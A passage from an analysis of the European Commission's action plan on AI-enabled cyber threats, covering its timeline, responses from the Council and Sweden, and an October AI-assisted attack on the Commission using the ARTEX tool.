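In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence in cyberspace. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance said (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*).

By that standard the plan looks slow. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would more than double between the plan's adoption and the Blueprint's deadline at the end of December. The evaluation capacity will come later still. Virkkunen said it should be operational "by 2027", but in the plan the Commission promises only to "support the establishment" of the capacity in that year.

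Virkkunen called the Commission's response "immediate". The plan came exactly three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which is fast for an institution that has to consult 27 countries. ENISA published its first guidance on the same day as the plan, but much of the plan consists of work that will start later.

She argued more convincingly that existing AI tools can help defenders manage vulnerabilities, detect threats and respond to incidents. A hospital that takes three months to install a patch can improve without waiting for the Blueprint or for Mythos. The criticism of slowness is therefore fair for access and evaluation, where delay does more harm with every new model, but much less so for patching, where the organisations themselves cause most of the delay.

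### Formal follow-up

The European Commission sent the plan to the Parliament, the Council and the EU's two advisory committees, one representing employers, workers and other groups and the other representing regional and local authorities. None of them has to vote on it or reply, because it is not a proposal for a law.

The Council of the EU received the plan on 8 July. The agenda for its working party on cyber issues on 20 July listed presentations of the plan but no decision on it. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre was to speak next about its own risk assessment and guidelines for using AI in the public sector, so at least one country was already working on the kind of advice the plan asks ENISA to give.

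The Council does not appear to have adopted conclusions on the plan by the end of November. National parliaments routinely receive such documents. Estonia's parliament registered the plan on 17 July, a filing step that implies no opinion of it.

In its memo, the Swedish government welcomes the plan but opposes any arrangement that would mainly centralise access to advanced models in ENISA. It wants the Commission and ENISA to support and coordinate testing while countries keep developing their own expertise.

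The plan does not propose to centralise access in this way, and it names national authorities among the organisations that should get models. Sweden still has some reason to be wary, because the Blueprint is to include a mechanism to streamline access, which could turn into a single European office, and it was ENISA that received Mythos 5 in September. A country with its own capable specialists could lose time waiting for such an office. Sweden can't count on other countries to agree, since a smaller one without such specialists might welcome the office.

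Sweden's Ministry of Defence (Försvarsdepartementet) called its position preliminary and said it had not sent the plan out for consultation. It expected further discussion in the Council, for example among telecommunications ministers. Almost eight weeks after the plan was adopted, it recorded the positions of the other governments and the EU institutions as "not yet known".

### The October attack on the Commission

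On 22 October the Commission detected an attack on its own systems, and it confirmed the attack four weeks later. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier called it an "AI-generated" campaign (Cameron, 2026, *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*). The Commission took several applications offline as a precaution and had restored most of them by 19 November.

Martin reports that the attack disrupted the Commission's personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand. He did not name the tool, but Politico reported that CERT-EU had identified it as ARTEX, an open source program that uses commercial AI models to find and exploit vulnerabilities. The FBI had warned a week earlier that criminals and governments were using ARTEX widely, and that some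 intruders had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

Neither Martin nor Cameron mentions the action plan, and it is unclear whether the attack changed anyone's opinion of it. The attack supports both sides of the argument about speed. ARTEX came out in July, the same month as the plan, and attackers had reportedly used it against the Commission before the Blueprint or the testing platform was ready. But ARTEX runs on commercial models and does not need Mythos. Shaun Williams of the security company SentinelOne told Martin that such tools let attackers exploit flaws in internet-facing devices faster, more cheaply and with less skill. Access to a restricted model would not by itself protect an organisation that leaves such devices unpatched, which supports the Commission's decision to devote so much of the plan to ordinary repairs.
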